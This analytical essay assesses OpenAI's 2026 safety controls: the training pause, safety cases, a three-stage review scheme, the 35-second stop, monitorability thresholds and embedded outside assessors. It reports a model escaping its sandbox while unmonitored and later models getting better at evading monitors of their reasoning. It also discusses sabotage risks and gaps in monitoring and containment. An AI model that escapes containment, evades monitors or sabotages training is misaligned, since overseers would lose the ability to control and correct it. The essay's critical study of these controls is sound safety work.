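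Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that OpenAI used its eleven-day pause in training for safety and security reviews. Eleven days is a short time to redesign a research organisation's security, but it may be enough to find and fix one faulty control. For the pause to set a precedent, OpenAI would need to state what the reviews had to establish before training could resume. Otherwise, a future pause of two days or two months would be equally consistent with what it did in 2026.

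### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, while the pause was still in force. A safety case is a structured argument that something is safe enough to operate, with evidence for each step. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

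The idea would fill a gap in the 2025 framework, where a Safeguards Report starts from a proposed deployment and no equivalent document supports a decision to go on training. Suppose OpenAI wants to continue a reinforcement learning run. Its staff might argue that the model has a 2% chance of getting out of its sandbox during the run, and that monitors would fail to stop 5% of such escapes in time. If the two failures were independent, the chance of an uncontrolled escape would be

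0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. A reviewer could then attack the argument at a definite point. The most obvious weakness is independence, since a model skilled enough to break the sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitors. If monitors missed half of the escapes that such a model managed, the chance would be one in a hundred. But the safety case still wouldn't show whether one in a hundred, or one in a thousand, was acceptable. Somebody has to set that limit separately, and "sufficiently minimize" doesn't do it.

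OpenAI wrote that such documentation "should be required" before a run continues, which leaves it unclear whether a government would impose the requirement or OpenAI would impose it on its own staff. The company distinguished ordinary documentation from a full safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star", and conceded that the rigour of aviation may not be possible for AI because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It said it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but did not make clear whether this was the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

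By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which suggests that they had gone from an aspiration to a practice within two months. Their value depends on whether a weak case can stop a training run. If staff write the safety case after deciding to continue, it will mostly record their reasons for that decision.

The September sentence also leaves out pretraining. This makes some sense for the risk of escape, which is much more likely during reinforcement learning, when a model may use tools and act on computer systems, than during pretraining, when it only learns to predict text. It makes less sense for the risk of theft, because a model acquires much of its knowledge in pretraining, including what it knows about biology, and a thief can do the later training elsewhere.

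### Three stages of control

OpenAI's account of 18 November, with its safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment, comes nearest to a specification.

The research stage has the most specific requirements. Training takes place offline, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a stop, and a model in research must then stop producing output within 35 seconds.

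The 35-second figure is useful because an outside assessor could test it by ordering a stop at a random time and timing it. But it only measures the time after the order. If OpenAI's August targets for handling alerts still apply, a model could act for an hour before anyone gave the order, and the 35 seconds would add little to the total. The automatic stop is better for the one event it covers, because nobody has to decide anything. It wouldn't help with sabotage inside the sandbox, such as a model tampering with the code that trains its successor.

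OpenAI's scheme calls for alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour during internal deployment. It adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment. These safeguards resemble those in the 2025 framework but apply whether or not the model has been found to be High or Critical. This is an improvement because a model can become dangerous weeks before a test shows it.

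Safeguards that depend on an estimate of a model's capabilities can fail when the estimate is too low, as happened in July. According to Constantin, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because, in chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated what it could do. If monitoring had been compulsory for every frontier model, that mistake wouldn't have left this one unmonitored.

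In August OpenAI had already made its new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at "Sol capability and above". The framework has no threshold between High and Critical, but this rule works as an informal one because GPT-5.6 Sol was High in cybersecurity. Using an existing model as the marker lets staff run Sol and a new model on the same tests. The rule is still vague, because a new model may be stronger than Sol at hacking and weaker at biology, and OpenAI would have to decide which comparison counts.

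The November scheme is weak mainly because it only describes how OpenAI manages risk, and a company can change its practice without breaking a promise. The 2025 framework firmly requires a halt to development but gives almost no detail about the protections needed to resume. OpenAI could fix both problems by adding the November controls to the framework as minimum requirements for a Critical model, and promising to halt development whenever one of them fails.

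### Thresholds for every developer

Developers that agreed to OpenAI's 30 November proposal would accept limits on superintelligence and would have to demonstrate their safeguards before each new capability threshold. Faisal reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

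OpenAI had been moving towards this for some time. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from 21 September, called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. The company separately pledged to start a voluntary effort with other developers "with or without government support", and to argue for international methods of deciding when development should slow or stop. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised that concrete policy proposals for pacing frontier AI development would come "soon".

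The November text isn't yet concrete enough for a developer to follow. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show monitorability, meaning that people can reliably keep track of what the model does. Faisal points out that the proposal has no number for that threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement. OpenAI also hasn't specified what evidence would pass the monitoring test, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that this is a separate judgement from where to put the threshold. Reviewers could use even a perfect perplexity score only to decide when to examine a model.

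Monitorability is a good first test because so many of OpenAI's other protections rely on it. It would also be awkward for OpenAI, because GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks monitoring written reasoning has, or soon will have, little value where it matters, though he accepts that monitors which see both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed depends on the missing standard. A rule that monitoring must not get worse from one model to the next might have stopped it.

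The proposal would hold OpenAI and its competitors to the same thresholds, so that a careful developer doesn't lose ground by waiting. The marginal-risk clause in the 2025 framework instead lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards in response to a careless competitor. Shared thresholds are the better answer if rivals agree to them, but for now OpenAI has adopted the clause.

OpenAI could also apply the thresholds to itself without waiting for others. It has already shown that it will accept some competitive disadvantage, since it describes the September pause that way. On the day the proposal appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks to make them safer. That commitment is narrow and temporary, but outsiders can understand what it forbids.

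### What a Critical standard would still need

A Critical standard would first need criteria for what the safeguards must achieve. The aims that OpenAI published on 1 September had no figures. The November scheme adds one, the 35 seconds, and always requires frontier training to be isolated from the internet. The other criteria are still only qualitative. A complete criterion might limit the time from a model's first harmful action to when it stops, including the time people take to notice and decide what to do.

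OpenAI has made more progress on evidence. Safety cases would structure the argument, and the company uses its own models to attack the containment and test whether it holds. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Its protocols include a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. Assessors with this access could check claims about training that customers never see.

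SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why outside checks are useful. SecureBio received access on 26 October and found that an early version, tested without OpenAI's separate biology classifiers, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. It reported preliminary findings four days later, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Customers would probably have been safe anyway, because the versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. But a model in development may run without those external safeguards, so its own refusals matter more during development. This assessment took place shortly before release, and similar checks during training would have to start much earlier.

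Neither safety cases nor embedded assessors can set the standard that safeguards must meet. If METR found, for example, that monitors missed 3% of serious sabotage attempts, OpenAI would still have to decide whether a Critical model could continue training. The 2025 framework leaves that decision to OpenAI's leadership and gives outside assessors no vote.

The level of security is the least developed part. Cutting a model off from the internet makes it harder for the model to escape and for outsiders to steal it, but does much less to stop theft by an employee with legitimate access. None of the four measures specifies what kind of attacker a model's weights must be protected against, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and this matters most in biology.

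OpenAI has now specified only one narrow stopping condition, an automatic stop that ends a particular job when the model reaches the internet. It doesn't determine when OpenAI must stop developing the model or who may restart development. The reviews between stages come close to a rule for resuming, but a model can stay in the research stage for months and become much more capable without a review. Requiring OpenAI to renew the safety case at fixed intervals during training would close that gap.

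An internal document could satisfy the halt clause. One may well exist for cybersecurity, because OpenAI has described so much of its practice there. There is less reason to think one exists for biology, where no OpenAI model is known to have reached Critical.

AI self-improvement is more urgent. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High, the level by which OpenAI was supposed to have made significant progress on the protections needed for Critical. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and alignment checks, which go beyond the security controls the framework requires at High. Mowshowitz calls these steps "not nothing" but doesn't expect they would be enough if it mattered most. They also address only part of the danger. A model that does only the research OpenAI assigns it could still speed up development beyond what people can oversee, and isolating it from the internet wouldn't slow it down. To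 prevent this, a Critical standard would have to limit how fast OpenAI may build each successor, or specify how much of the work people must understand before the next training run begins.
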